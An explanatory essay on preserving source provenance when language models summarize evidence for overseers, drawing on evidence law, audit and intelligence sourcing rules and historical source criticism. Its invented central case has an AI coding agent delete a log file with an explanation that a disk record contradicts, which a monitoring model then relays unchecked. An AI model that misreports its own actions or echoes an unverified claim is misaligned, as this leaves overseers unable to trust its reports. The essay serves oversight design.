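# Preserving source provenance when language models summarize evidence for overseers

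## What source information is and who relies on it

Source information is what a reader knows about who produced a piece of evidence, how they came to know what they report, and how often they have been right before. Courts, auditors and intelligence services all have written rules about it, because the same claim deserves more belief from one source than from another. A claim's provenance is the record of where it came from and what happened to it on the way to the reader. *PROV-Overview* (Groth and Moreau, 2013) introduces a standard that lets computers exchange such records. It defines provenance as information about the people, activities and things behind a piece of data that a reader can use to assess the data's quality, reliability or trustworthiness.

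People now use language models, which are programs that generate text, to condense evidence that somebody has to judge. The overseer is the person or body that must judge the evidence, and the summarizer is the model, or chain of models, that condenses it. A summary can keep a claim but lose its provenance.

### The log-file case

The following case is invented. A company lets an AI coding agent (a language model that can run commands on a computer as well as write text) work on one of its servers. During the job the agent deletes a log file, the running record that software keeps of its own activity. An overseer must decide whether this was routine cleanup or something that needs investigating. The case file holds five items:

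1. The operating system's record of the delete command.
2. The agent's statement that it was freeing disk space.
3. A note from a monitoring model, a second AI model that watches the first. The note calls the deletion routine cleanup, and the monitoring model had nothing to go on except the agent's statement.
4. A message from an engineer, repeating the monitoring model's note.
5. A disk record showing ample free space at the time.

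The overseer does not open the file. A summarizer has processed it and produced one line: "Several sources indicate routine cleanup."

Items 2, 3 and 4 do indicate routine cleanup, so the line has some basis. But all three go back to a single statement by the agent under examination. The line also omits item 5, which conflicts with the agent's explanation, and doesn't mention that item 1, probably the most solid evidence in the file, establishes only that the deletion happened, not why. Nobody looked into the matter, but an overseer who reads "several sources" will think that several people or instruments did.

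A fuller version might read: "The operating system recorded the deletion. The agent says it was freeing disk space; a monitoring note and an engineer's message repeat that explanation. A disk record shows ample free space." This version uses about thirty words instead of five, but it would probably lead the overseer to check the disk record.

Item 5 undermines the reason the agent gave, so the file is worth opening. But none of this proves that the agent was hiding something. The agent may clear old logs as a habit, however full the disk is, or it may have misread how full the disk was.

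### What a reader can ask about a source

A source cue is any detail about a source that helps a reader decide how much to believe it. The log-file case depends on six of these cues.

Authorship covers who produced an item and any interest they have in the outcome. The operating system has no stake in how the overseer rules, but the agent's own conduct is in question, and its training may have favored statements that make its work look good. Several of the *Federal Rules of Evidence*, which apply in U.S. federal courts, deal with authorship. Rule 901 requires whoever offers an item to produce evidence that it is what they claim it is. Rule 804 admits certain statements by absent witnesses if the statement was so contrary to the speaker's interest that a reasonable person would have made it only if they believed it. The agent's statement doesn't go against its interest in this way, since an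 agent might well say it was freeing disk space whether or not it deleted the file innocently.

Source reliability is how often a source has been right, or can be expected to be. If an agent has explained a hundred earlier deletions and every explanation checked out, its next one deserves more trust than a newcomer's. A machine source's reliability depends on whether its process works and whether anyone could have tampered with it. An agent with administrator rights might be able to edit the operating system's record, in which case item 1 is only as reliable as the protection around it. Auditors face the same problem when a company gives them electronic data it received from a bank. *AS 1105*, the evidence standard of the PCAOB, which oversees audits of American public companies, requires the auditor to find out how the company received and handled the data, and then to either test whether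 the company changed it or test the controls over its handling.

Information credibility is how likely a particular report is to be true in light of other evidence. Intelligence services grade it separately from the reliability of the source. An agent with a spotless record can still give an explanation that the disk record contradicts. When two pieces of audit evidence conflict, the PCAOB standard requires the auditor to do whatever further work is necessary to resolve the conflict. A summary such as "Several sources indicate routine cleanup" hides the conflict from the overseer, who then has no reason to do that work.

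Source access is how a source came to know something, whether by direct observation, from a record, by inference or from someone else. The operating system logged the command as it ran. The monitoring model inferred a motive from the agent's words, and the engineer got that inference from the monitoring model. The agent is the only first-hand source in the file on its own reasons, though it is hard to know whether a language model can report its reasons accurately. Courts care a great deal about access. Rule 602 lets an ordinary witness testify only to matters of which the witness has personal knowledge. The rules also generally exclude hearsay, meaning a statement made outside the present hearing that a party offers as proof of what it asserts. When one hearsay statement contains another, Rule 805 requires each to qualify for an exception. The legal definition covers only statements by people,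 so the agent's words would not strictly count, but if the agent and the monitoring model were people, item 4 would contain three layers of hearsay. Rule 803 makes it easier to admit routine business records, provided that someone with knowledge supplied the information at or near the time and that making such records was regular practice. Items 1 and 5 look most like such records.

Two reports are independent if they rest on separate observations, and not if one derives from the other. Items 2, 3 and 4 amount to one observation. Circular reporting occurs when a single report comes back through several channels and a reader counts it as several. Probability theory can quantify how little the repeats should add. To keep testimony independent at trial, Rule 615 requires the judge, if a party asks, to send witnesses out of the courtroom so that they cannot hear one another. Auditors also use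 "independent" in a second sense, which concerns the author's interest. The PCAOB rates evidence from a knowledgeable source "independent of the company" above evidence from inside it. The monitoring model could be independent in this second sense but not in the first. It might belong to an outside firm with no stake in the agent's success, and its note would still contain only what the agent told it. Two other rules in the audit standard fit this case closely. Asking a company's staff is never enough by itself to support a conclusion that a control works, and collecting more evidence of the same type cannot make up for its poor quality.

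Reader access is whether the overseer can open and check the original item. In the log-file case, this depends on whether the summary includes a link and whether that link leads to the file itself. A link to the engineer's message would tell the overseer very little. The Intelligence Community's *Sourcing Requirements for Disseminated Analytic Products*, a 2015 directive to the American intelligence agencies, instructs analysts to cite the most original source that presents the information in usable form. Citations must also let readers find and retrieve the source.

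The same directive calls for a source descriptor, a short note on factors that affect one source's quality, such as access, motivation, possible bias and expertise. For item 3 it might read "automated monitor; saw only the agent's statement; did not check the disk." The directive also strongly encourages a statement about the sources as a group, covering their strengths and weaknesses, which ones matter most to the key judgments, and which meaningfully corroborate or conflict with one another. "Several sources indicate" is a poor example of such a statement. Some loss of provenance is deliberate, since the Intelligence Community's directive warns against exhaustive source lists and agencies are made to remove sourcing from products meant for public release.

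### Accuracy and provenance

A summary can be factually accurate and still mislead readers about provenance, meaning where its statements came from. Suppose the summarizer had written: "The agent deleted a log file. It reported that it was freeing disk space. A monitoring model classed the deletion as routine cleanup. An engineer described it in the same way." A fact-checker who compared each sentence with the case file would find no errors, but the overseer would wrongly believe that three parties had reached the same view independently.

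This version contains no errors, so repairing it means adding words. The third sentence needs "on the basis of the agent's report" at the end, and the fourth needs "repeating the monitor's note". The disk record needs its own sentence, because the other sentences remain true without it.

A summary can also attribute a claim correctly when the claim itself is false. "The agent says it deleted the file to free disk space" has the correct provenance even if the agent made up the explanation. The overseer learns whose claim it is and can discount it accordingly.

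### Why overseers read summaries at all

An overseer with only five items should read them all, but real files are larger. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests AI agents before and after their release. Its *Transcript analysis for AI agent evaluations* (2025) describes one exercise in which agents built on nine models attempted 71 hacking tasks and produced 6,390 transcripts, many of them as long as a novel. A single transcript can run to hundreds of thousands of tokens (the words and fragments of words that a model processes), according to *Analyzing long agent transcripts*, Transluce's introduction to its software for examining agents. Staff at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the American government's testing body, could not feasibly check every transcript for cheating by hand, so CAISI built a system of language-model reviewers to help with the search.

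An agent's transcript is a mixed file, much like the one in the log-file case. It typically contains the instruction the agent received, the agent's own commentary, the commands it issued and the computer's output. A sentence of commentary and the line of machine output next to it can differ completely in authorship and access.

Speed and technical difficulty also push overseers to rely on summaries. An agent can do in minutes what takes a reviewer an afternoon to retrace, and overseers may have to decide whether to halt it sooner than that. The operating system's record of a deletion may be a line of codes and file paths that a board member or a judge cannot interpret without help.

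Courts had to deal with voluminous records long before AI. The advisory committee's note to Rule 1006, *Summaries to Prove Content*, calls summaries "the only practicable means" of getting the contents of such records before judge and jury. The rule permits a summary only if whoever offers it makes the originals or duplicates available for the other parties to examine. The judge and jury, who are the overseers here, get a short document that the other parties can use the records to challenge. Some AI evaluation tools now serve a similar purpose. AISI has introduced Transect, open-source software that helps evaluators follow an agent's work and check their interpretation against the transcript.

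### How a language model turns documents into a summary

To produce a summary, a program gives the model a single text containing an instruction ("summarize this case file") and the documents, and the model continues that text. CSET's *The Surprising Power of Next Word Prediction*, an explainer from a research center at Georgetown University, says that the model calculates a probability for each possible next word, the system adds one of the most likely words to the text, and the process repeats. The model learns these probabilities in training, where it predicts the next word across an enormous body of writing and an algorithm adjusts the model's internal numbers after each prediction. Further training teaches it to follow instructions. Most current models also use a mechanism called attention, which helps the model focus on the parts of its input that matter most for the task, according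 to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*.

This procedure keeps no separate record of which source made each claim. An attribution such as "according to the monitoring model" is ordinary text in the input, and it appears in the summary only if the model generates it. The summary can also include material from training. Programs often delete old logs to save space, and people write about it, so "routine cleanup" may be a likely phrase before the model has processed anything in the file.

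Often the documents do not all fit, or nobody has picked out the relevant ones. Retrieval solves this by fetching documents before the model answers. Oche, Folashade and colleagues (2025), in *A Systematic Review of Key Retrieval-Augmented Generation (RAG) Systems*, lay out the usual steps. Software cuts the documents into passages and converts each passage into a list of numbers, a vector, that represents its meaning. It converts the user's question in the same way and scores each passage by how well the two vectors match:

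sim(x, d) = E_q(x) · E_p(d)

Here x is the question, d is a passage, and E_q and E_p are the programs that turn the question and the passage into vectors. The dot multiplies the two vectors entry by entry and adds up the results. Because the vectors represent meaning, a question about "financial earnings" can bring up a passage on "quarterly revenue". A second model may re-rank the best candidates. The top passages, typically three to five, then go to the language model with the question.

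Retrieval has real advantages for provenance. The model can write from identifiable documents instead of from whatever its training left behind, and its answer can include references to them. But the score measures relevance to the question. Who wrote a passage affects it only so far as the passage's own wording happens to reveal the author, and no term registers whether one passage copies another. The same gap shows in the formula that Oche and colleagues give for the whole process:

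P(y | x) = Σ P_ret(z_i | x) · P_gen(y | x, z_i)

The probability of an answer y is a sum over the retrieved passages z_i. Each passage contributes one term, the probability of retrieving it multiplied by the probability that the model outputs y given that passage, so a statement and two copies of it contribute three terms.

Suppose the overseer in the log-file case asks, "Why did the agent delete the log file?" and the system fetches three passages. The agent's statement, the monitoring note and the engineer's message are all about the deletion and its purpose, so they will probably score highest. The disk record is a row of figures with no mention of the agent or the log, so it may well rank fourth or fifth, in which case the language model never receives it. If the model then writes "Several sources indicate routine cleanup," that is a fair summary of the passages it received.

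## How intelligence services grade sources

An intelligence officer often has to pass on a report from somebody the reader will never meet. During the Second World War, the British Admiralty's Naval Intelligence Division developed a shorthand for how far to trust such a report. NATO still uses it, under the name of the Admiralty code. An officer gives each report a letter for source reliability and a number for information credibility. Samet (1975), in *Subjective Interpretation of Reliability and Accuracy Scales for Evaluating Military Intelligence*, lists the labels that the U.S. Army used at the time:

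| Letter | Source reliability | Number | Information credibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Completely reliable | 1 | Confirmed by other sources |
| B | Usually reliable | 2 | Probably true |
| C | Fairly reliable | 3 | Possibly true |
| D | Not usually reliable | 4 | Doubtfully true |
| E | Unreliable | 5 | Improbable |
| F | Reliability cannot be judged | 6 | Truth cannot be judged |

A report marked C2 comes from a fairly reliable source (C) and is probably true (2). The Army called the number "accuracy", and NATO now labels a 1 "completely credible", but little else has changed.

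The letter depends mainly on the source's record, and the number on how well the report fits everything else the officer knows. Officers should judge the two separately, so an unlikely story from a source with an excellent record can be graded A5, and a known liar's story can be graded E1 if others confirm it. F is for a source with no record and 6 is for information that the officer has nothing to compare with, so they are not the lowest grades.

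### Grading the log-file case

To grade the five items in the log-file case, a grader needs some facts about the sources. Suppose that the agent is new and nobody has checked its explanations before. The monitoring model and the engineer have both usually been right, and the agent had no way to edit the system's records. A careful grader might then arrive at this:

| Item | Claim | Grade | Reason |
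|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Operating system's record | The agent deleted the file | A1 | Protected record; the agent's own account agrees |
| 2. Agent's statement | It was freeing disk space | F4 | No track record; the disk record conflicts |
| 3. Monitoring model's note | The deletion was routine cleanup | B4 | Good track record; same conflict |
| 4. Engineer's message | The deletion was routine cleanup | B4 | Good track record; same conflict |
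| 5. Disk record | There was ample free space | A2 | Protected record; no second measurement |

These grades would help the overseer more than "Several sources indicate routine cleanup." Every item that supports routine cleanup is graded 4, which is a reason to look further.

The grader could assign these grades only because they knew where items 3 and 4 came from. A hurried grader might see three items that agree and mark each one 1, "confirmed by other sources". An older NATO definition guarded against this by reserving the 1 for information that originates from a different source than the existing reports. But that definition doesn't help a grader who has only the engineer's message and can't tell that it repeats the monitoring note.

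The code also has no symbol for a source's access to the information it reports. The monitoring model was rated B based on cases where it had evidence to examine, but here it had only the agent's statement. A claim that came from an F source now has a B only because a more reliable source repeated it.

### Tests of the code

Baker, McKendry and Mace (1968), as described by Samet, studied how officers used the code in an Army field exercise. Fewer than half of the reports had grades. Of those that did, 87% had a matching letter and number, such as A1, B2 or C3, and 74% were B2.

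Those grades may have been correct, if most sources in the exercise really were usually reliable and most of their reports probably true. Samet also points out that when an officer knows nothing else about a subject, the source's record is the best guide to whether the report is true, so the number ought to follow the letter. Still, a follow-up by Baker and Mace suggests that officers had trouble with the task. Officers on an intelligence course gave a different letter from the school's answer about one time in seven, and a different number about half the time. A flow diagram of simple questions did not improve the results.

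Samet wanted to know what the grades meant to the people reading them. The participants were 37 Army captains near the end of a military intelligence course, 21 of whom had used the code before. In one task, each captain imagined a report that their camp would be attacked the next day. The report had only a letter or only a number, and the captain estimated the probability of an attack. These were the averages:

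| Letter | Mean probability | Number | Mean probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.86 | 1 | 0.93 |
| B | 0.73 | 2 | 0.79 |
| C | 0.57 | 3 | 0.61 |
| D | 0.36 | 4 | 0.38 |
| E | 0.18 | 5 | 0.21 |

The averages fall in fairly even steps, but individual captains disagreed widely. Answers ranged from 0.40 to 0.80 for both C and 3, from about 0.15 to 0.70 for D, from 0.53 to 0.90 for 2, and from about 0.15 to 0.65 for 4. Answers for "completely reliable" ranged from about 0.65 to 0.99, and those for "confirmed by other sources" from 0.70 to certainty. At the bottom of both scales, answers ranged from about 0.05 to about 0.55, so at least one captain thought an "improbable" report was more likely true than false. When an officer writes C to mean 0.80, a reader may take it to mean 0.40 without either of them noticing.

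The captains agreed much more about the order of the ratings than about their probabilities. When they gave probabilities for all 25 combinations of A to E with 1 to 5, the average correlation between two captains' rankings was 0.89. So a reader can use the code to decide which of two reports to prefer, but it is a poor way to communicate how likely either is to be true.

Across the same 25 combinations, the number affected the average probability far more than the letter did. Going from 1 to 5 with the letter fixed lowered it by 0.61, while going from A to E with the number fixed lowered it by 0.28. A report from an unreliable source, confirmed by others (E1), averaged 0.75, compared with 0.38 for an improbable report from a completely reliable source (A5).

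Few captains treated the two scales as separate. Samet gave them one half of a grade and asked how likely each possible value of the other half was. Only 10 of the 37 answered as if the letter and number were unrelated, as the Army's manual implied. The other 27 expected matching pairs, much like the ones officers had produced in the field exercise. When Samet asked directly, 24 said they could not truly judge the two independently.

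Much more recently, 74 Canadian and British intelligence analysts and 175 members of the public were shown pairs of grades with no report attached. They used sliders from 0 to 100 to rate how accurate, informative and trustworthy information with each pair would be, and how likely they would be to use it. The letter and the number affected most of these ratings about equally, but the letter had more effect on trustworthiness. This differs from Samet's result, possibly because Samet's captains had a concrete report and were estimating the chance of an attack, not the quality of the information. The analysts and the public gave broadly similar answers, but this may be weak evidence about the effect of training in the code, because only 62% of the analysts said they were familiar with the scales.

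Participants rated the same pairs twice, which showed whether each reader interpreted a pair consistently. Earlier, smaller experiments had suggested that readers were more consistent when the letter and number agreed (A1, E5) than when they clashed (A5, E1). That would be a problem for the code, since clashing pairs are the reason for having two grades. However, ratings for A1 and E5 tend to fall near the ends of the scale, where the scoring rule in those experiments produced smaller errors. Under a new rule that produces slightly larger errors there, both groups had their smallest errors on moderately mismatched pairs such as A3 and C1, and the analysts had their largest errors on matching pairs.

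The new rule gave a similar pattern on the older data. A fairer comparison uses only pairs with middling ratings. In that comparison, readers rated C3 more consistently than E1, but not clearly more consistently than A5. It is still unclear whether clashing grades make readers less consistent.

### Replacing two grades with one probability

Samet concluded that the Army should replace the letter and number with a single figure for the likelihood that the report is true. An officer would work it out from everything available, including the source's record, other reports that agree or disagree, and the time and place. The figure would stay with the report. "The probability that camp X will be attacked is 0.70" leaves much less room for interpretation than "fairly reliable". Speakers of different languages can also understand the number, and a computer can use it directly.

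Under this plan, the Army would still track each source's record. It would keep a figure for each source, perhaps with separate figures for different subjects, and revise it as reports proved true or false. The figure would help managers choose sources, and officers would use it as the estimate when they knew only who the source was.

Samet acknowledged that the main difficulty is whether officers can estimate probabilities well. About 70% of the reports they mark 0.70 should turn out to be true. Officers would probably need training that showed them how their past estimates had turned out. Of the captains, 21 favored a single scale and 16 opposed it. NATO analysts argued for a numerical system as early as 1970, but NATO's 2016 doctrine still uses the letter and the number.

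Irwin and Mandel (2019) argue in *Improving information evaluation for intelligence production* that current grading methods "mask rather than effectively guide subjectivity". A grade such as B2 is one officer's opinion, though it looks like a measurement, and the reader cannot see the reasoning behind it. Irwin and Mandel propose flexible guidelines suited to the context instead of rigid, all-purpose methods, and they offer a list of questions that analysts could routinely work through.

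Their complaint applies to a single probability too. Suppose the overseer in the log-file case receives "routine cleanup: 0.3". This is clearer than "doubtfully true", but the overseer cannot tell that three of the items come from one statement, or that the disk record has already lowered the figure. If the overseer then reads the disk record and lowers the figure again, the same evidence counts twice. A probability reports a conclusion about a claim well, but whether it is enough depends on what other evidence the overseer has.

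### Curveball

A grade can reflect a doubt about a source only if the grader knows about the doubt. Curveball was the code name of an Iraqi defector who described mobile factories for biological weapons. Germany's intelligence service controlled him and passed his information to the Pentagon's Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA). According to the Los Angeles Times' *Intelligence Analysts Whiffed on a ‘Curveball’*, the DIA sent out "almost 100 reports" from him between January 2000 and September 2001, and the CIA never had access to him.

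Official wording became more confident over time. In December 2000, an American intelligence report attributed the claim to a single source and said the agencies could not confirm it. In October 2001, CIA analysts judged that Iraq was still producing at least three biological agents. The National Intelligence Estimate of October 2002, a joint assessment by the American agencies, stated that Iraq had biological weapons. Its account of the mobile factories relied mainly on Curveball. Secretary of State Colin Powell presented the claim to the United Nations on February 5, 2003. After the invasion, investigators found no evidence that the factories had existed. The CIA declared Curveball's reporting a fabrication in May 2004.

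There had been doubts about Curveball and about the informants who seemed to back him up, and several had surfaced well before the Estimate:

| Date | Doubt | How far it got |
|---|---|---|
| May 2000 | An American official met Curveball, who seemed to have a hangover and spoke excellent English, although his handlers had said he spoke none | CIA weapons analysts knew of the drinking concern; it reached CIA operations supervisors by email on February 4, 2003 |
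| Early 2001 | His handlers reported that he was out of control and that they could not find him | CIA weapons analysts, but no analysts outside the CIA |
| 2001 | Images of a site he had described showed a wall across the route the mobile factories supposedly took | Analysts set it aside, suggesting that Iraq might have put up a temporary wall to deceive them |
| April 2002 | A second allied service believed much of his reporting but doubted his reliability, and thought some of his behavior typical of a fabricator | CIA weapons analysts, who went on trusting him |
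| May 2002 | The DIA issued a notice that another informant, who had also described mobile laboratories, was a fabricator | The DIA did not withdraw his report, and analysts were using it again by July; nobody told Powell |

Some of these doubts never reached the people who needed them. Others reached the CIA's weapons analysts, who overrode them because Curveball's descriptions were detailed and technically plausible. Like Samet's captains, the analysts gave more weight to the content of a report than to the reliability of its source. The presidential commission that investigated the failure concluded that the analysts were "unduly wedded to a source that supported their assumptions" (quoted in OnTheIssues, 2005).

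The commission also criticized the DIA for not even trying to validate Curveball. The DIA's human intelligence service saw itself as a conduit and considered validation the analysts' job. But analysts working from written reports can only check whether a story is consistent and plausible, not whether the source was ever in a position to see what he described. In this case, they also could not examine the original interviews. The National Security Archive recounts that when a CIA manager, Margaret Henoch, made inquiries shortly before Powell's speech, the Germans refused to certify the information or hand over the transcripts.

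The apparent corroboration was also weak. At the time of the Estimate, analysts believed that three other informants supported Curveball, with one report each. One was the fabricator in the table, and another took back his story in October 2003. After the invasion, American forces found two trailers that the CIA presented as probable mobile factories. Curveball looked at photographs of the trailers and picked out components like those he had described, but this was not independent confirmation of his account. Investigators later concluded that the trailers were almost certainly for making hydrogen.

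His German handlers later told the Los Angeles Times that his information was often vague, mostly secondhand and impossible to confirm, and that they had made clear they could not verify it. They had an obvious interest in saying so once the claims had collapsed. If their account is right, though, his information was mostly secondhand, and a grade made up of a letter and a number cannot express that kind of detail about a source's access.

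### Citations and descriptions under Directive 206

The Intelligence Community's sourcing directive, Directive 206, mainly uses citations and short written descriptions for source information instead of letters and numbers. Its first version dates from October 2007 and the current one from January 2015. It applies to finished analysis based mainly on intelligence reports, diplomatic reports or public information.

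The basic element is the source reference citation, a numbered endnote. Analysts must add one whenever the text cites a source directly, and whenever a judgment, an estimate, an alternative hypothesis or a level of confidence depends on a source. So "we have moderate confidence" needs a citation if a particular source is the reason for the confidence. Each citation has these fields:

- who originated, wrote or owns the information
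- an identifier that leads to exactly one source
- the title and date, and the page number where there is one
- the secrecy classification of the citation, of the information taken from the source and of the whole source document
- a source descriptor, unless the main text already includes it

Analysts have to explain a source's relevance if it would not be clear to a reader who opened the source. Background reading goes in a separate list, which analysts may not use just to show how much they consulted.

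The source descriptor serves the same purpose as the Admiralty letter, which is to help readers judge how reliable a source is. Besides the source's access and motives, it can cover whether anyone has validated the source, how accurate, complete and current the information is, how a technical system collected it, and whether an adversary may have planted it or hidden other relevant information. Analysts also need a descriptor when the information is much older than the document that contains it. If the text names a source ("according to..."), the descriptor should appear beside the name so that readers who skip the endnotes still see it.

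For intelligence and diplomatic sources, analysts must take the descriptor from the source document. If they change it substantially, they must say so and explain why. This stops a warning from disappearing through successive rewrites. The rule would not have helped much with Curveball, because the most serious doubts about him were in emails and operational messages, not in the DIA's reports. The description that analysts would have copied from those reports was written by people who had not vetted him.

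A source summary statement, the directive's optional note on the sources as a group, would probably have been more useful in that case. To write a candid one for the 2002 Estimate, analysts would have had to state that the claim about mobile factories depended mainly on one man whom no CIA officer could question. According to the directive, these statements matter more as the sources become more numerous or complex.

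When an analyst relies on a source that may vanish, such as a web page that changes, a phone call or a chat session, the agency must keep a record of it for at least a year. When an assessment covers a stated period, the agency must keep its source information for that period or for five years, whichever is shorter. Agencies must also keep the fully sourced version of every product and any reduced versions. In an emergency, they can issue an assessment without complete sourcing, but they must reissue it with complete sourcing within 30 days.

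Readers are most likely to lose source information in reduced versions of a report, because a detailed description can expose an informant or a collection method. Public versions carry no sourcing. In copies for readers with lower clearance, agencies should keep the sourcing but may modify it, or remove it if necessary. They can drop individual fields as long as a reader with the right clearance could still find the source in an authorized system. Sometimes only an identifier is left. Readers with the right clearance can then recover the full description from the original, but everyone else learns only that a source exists and nothing about its quality.

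### Citing AI tools under Standard 206-01

Directive 206 has no specific rules for AI tools. In December 2024 the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which coordinates the American agencies, issued Standard 206-01 to apply the directive to public, commercial and open-source information. Federal News Network reported that the standard replaced an unpublished 2017 version and covers how to cite generative AI systems and models that classify data. The directive and the standard remain on the archived list in ODNI's *Intelligence Community Directives*, with a note that intelligence policies are under review.

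According to Pangea Research, the standard treats an AI tool as a source, and the citation must give readers enough detail to judge what the tool contributed and how far to trust it. Zubic, in *ICS 206–01*, lists what analysts should document: the system's name, the model version, the relevant settings, where the training data came from and measures of performance. These measures include precision, the share of the tool's positive findings that are correct, and recall, the share of true cases it finds.

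For generative AI, the prompt matters too. Mason's *Reliable and Verifiable OSINT* quotes a sample descriptor that names the platform and gives the analyst's prompt, which requested a report on Beijing with citations from *National Geographic*. The descriptor shows readers what the analyst wanted, but not which articles, if any, the model had available or whether the citations are real.

Pangea Research compares an AI tool to a human informant, treating the tool's training data as its access and its accuracy rate as its reliability. This works reasonably well for a model that identifies vehicles in satellite images. But the most important part of a summarizer's access is the set of documents it received for the job. Two summaries by the same model, with the same training data and accuracy rate, would deserve very different levels of trust if one of the case files lacked the disk record.

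A separate rule for data that has passed through several hands may be more useful for summaries. Pangea Research explains that when a data provider is not the original source, the citation should include who created or owns the original data, where it is hosted, and what changes or additions anyone has made. ODNI's *IC Policy Framework for Commercially Available Information* (2024) similarly requires agencies to make reasonable efforts to find out where commercial data originally came from and how it was generated. If these rules covered an engineer's message about a deleted log file, which they don't, the citation would have to name the agent as the origin of the explanation and note that the monitoring model had relabeled it "routine cleanup".

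The amount of sourcing also depends on the type of product. Pangea Research reports that a full analytic assessment needs citations with descriptions of source quality, while a curated product such as a daily media summary must identify its sources but needs less detail about their quality. This lighter standard is sensible when the reader wants to know what newspapers are reporting, but it would be risky for an AI summary of a case file, because the overseer may base a decision on it.

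It is less clear how to check that an AI summary meets any of these standards. Air University's *Measuring LLM Compliance with Analytic Tradecraft Standards*, from a U.S. Air Force unit, poses the research question of how to verify that intelligence summaries written by language models remain traceable to their sources.

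## How historians test where a document comes from

Directive 206 tells analysts to describe a source's access and motives, but not how to work them out when nobody can question the source. Historians regularly face this problem because most of their witnesses are dead. Their method is called source criticism. Bernheim's *Lehrbuch der historischen Methode und der Geschichtsphilosophie* (1903), the standard German handbook, divides it into two stages. The historian first decides whether to admit a source as evidence (external criticism), then whether the events it describes happened (internal criticism).

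Langlois and Seignobos cover the same two stages in a French handbook, translated as *Introduction to the Study of History*. They compare the historian to a chemist who knows a series of experiments only from the laboratory boy's report. An overseer with a summary is in a similar position, except that the original records often still exist.

### External criticism

Historians first ask where a document comes from, who wrote it and when. Universität Rostock's checklist for students, *Kurzschema Quellenkritik*, also includes the question of whom the author was addressing. A signature is not enough to answer these questions. The forger Vrain-Lucas offered the mathematician Michel Chasles letters signed with the names of Cleopatra and Mary Magdalene, and Chasles believed they were genuine.

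Historians check a document's handwriting, language and official formulas, and which events its author knew about. In *Apologie pour l'Histoire ou Métier d'Historien*, the French medievalist Bloch gives the example of a supposed twelfth-century charter on paper. All the known originals from that time are on parchment, and the charter's handwriting and vocabulary are wrong too, so it is a forgery. But Bloch warns against applying such tests mechanically. The oldest known charter in French dates from 1204. If somebody found one dated 1180, it might be a fake, or historians might have been wrong about when people began writing charters in French.

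A document can also have several authors. Medieval writers often continued somebody else's chronicle without marking where their own work began. Historians can sometimes separate the parts by style, but Langlois and Seignobos admit that this is difficult when the whole text is in "a level, colourless style". Language models tend to write summaries in this style.

Finally, the historian has to find out where the author got the information. Einhard, who wrote a life of Charlemagne in the ninth century, took parts of his description of Charlemagne from Suetonius's portrait of the Roman emperor Augustus. Bloch points out that in those parts we have no witness to Charlemagne at all. Editors in Germany and England printed borrowed passages in smaller type than original ones, which made it obvious that some famous chronicles were almost entirely copied.

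### Shared errors

Most ancient texts survive only as copies of copies. Editors work out which copies descend from which by comparing their mistakes, a method usually named after the nineteenth-century German scholar Karl Lachmann. Scribes working separately are unlikely to make the same mistakes in the same places, so copies with the same mistakes probably have a common ancestor. Correct passages don't help much, because all careful copies have them.

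Suppose the original record of a land sale is lost and three copies survive:

| Copy | Text |
|---|---|
| A | The abbot sold three fields, the north, the south and the east, to Hugh the miller. |
| B | The abbot sold three fields, the north and the east, to Hugh in May. |
| C | The abbot sold three fields, the north and the east, to John the miller in May. |

B and C both mention three fields but name only two. This shared error suggests a common source. C cannot be a copy of B, because it has "the miller", which B lacks. B is probably not a copy of C, because B agrees with A that the buyer was Hugh. So B and C most likely both come from a lost copy, which an editor might call X. X did not come from A, because A has no date.

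That leaves two independent witnesses, A and X. An editor who counted copies would leave out the south field, because two of the three copies omit it. An editor who counted witnesses would find one for and one against, and would keep the field because the word "three" supports A. The buyer was Hugh, since A and B agree on the name and come from separate lines. The date is in two copies but has only one witness, X. The restored text reads: "The abbot sold three fields, the north, the south and the east, to Hugh the miller in May."

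A single word missing from two copies is weak evidence that they are related, because two scribes could easily skip the same item in a list. Editors therefore look for several shared errors, preferably unusual ones. The method becomes very difficult when a scribe blended two different copies. For this reason, Langlois and Seignobos want editors to publish their family tree of the copies, along with the readings they rejected, so that others can check their work.

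### Witnesses who repeat one another

Historians apply similar reasoning to accounts of events. Bloch observed in a 1914 speech to schoolboys, *Critique historique et critique du témoignage* (1950), that there is hardly more than one way to say "it is noon", but there are many ways to describe the battle of Waterloo. If two descriptions of Waterloo match closely, one author copied the other or both copied somebody else. Two accounts that differ in most respects and agree on a few points are therefore better evidence for those points than two accounts that agree on everything.

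Bloch's main example is General Marbot, who served under Napoleon. In his memoirs, Marbot claimed he crossed the flooded Danube by boat on the night of May 7, 1809, and brought back Austrian prisoners. Two other writers, Pelet and Ségur, told much the same story. But Ségur had copied Pelet, and Pelet was a friend of Marbot's who had no doubt heard the story from him. So the only real witness was Marbot, who had a strong motive to exaggerate. Army records put the Austrians on the other side of the river that night, and the flood had not yet begun. Marbot also didn't mention the crossing when he applied for promotion a few weeks later.

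In the log-file case, the agent corresponds to Marbot, the monitoring model to Pelet and the engineer to Ségur, though the evidence against Marbot is much stronger than the evidence against the agent.

Witnesses can make the same error without copying each other. Bloch trusts three separately compiled histories of prices when they agree, because their many small errors are unlikely to all run in the same direction. But he notes that three scales with the same defect will give the same wrong weight. Similarly, two monitoring models with similar training might misjudge a deletion in the same way without either having seen the other's note.

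The historians' own writings offer a small example of dependence between sources. In their handbook, Langlois and Seignobos mock scholars who split the difference between conflicting witnesses, as though "two and two make four" and "two and two make five" averaged out at four and a half. Bloch's 1914 speech contains the same joke, as well as the comparison with the laboratory boy. He may have read the handbook, or these may have been stock lines in French lecture rooms. Either way, the speech and the handbook are not fully independent authorities on method.

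When historians can't tell whether two accounts are independent, the handbook's advice is not to treat their agreement as conclusive.

### Chains of transmission

Ideally, a historian would trace every secondhand statement back through each intermediary to the original observer. Langlois and Seignobos consider this almost always impossible, because the intermediaries are unknown. They mention one exception, the old collections of Arab traditions, which list the intermediaries.

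The best-known traditions of this kind are hadith, reports of what the Prophet Muhammad said and did. A hadith has a text and a chain of names showing who heard it from whom. Muslim scholars compiled biographical dictionaries of the transmitters, covering when they lived, where they traveled, who taught them, and how honest and accurate they were. These let scholars grade each person in a chain and check whether each could have met the next. In the ninth century, Muslim ibn al-Hajjaj accepted a link between reliable contemporaries who could have met, while stricter critics wanted evidence that they had.

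A weak link weakens the whole report, however trustworthy the last person in the chain is. A hadith scholar would therefore not give the engineer's message the B it got under the Admiralty code, because its chain starts with an agent that has no track record.

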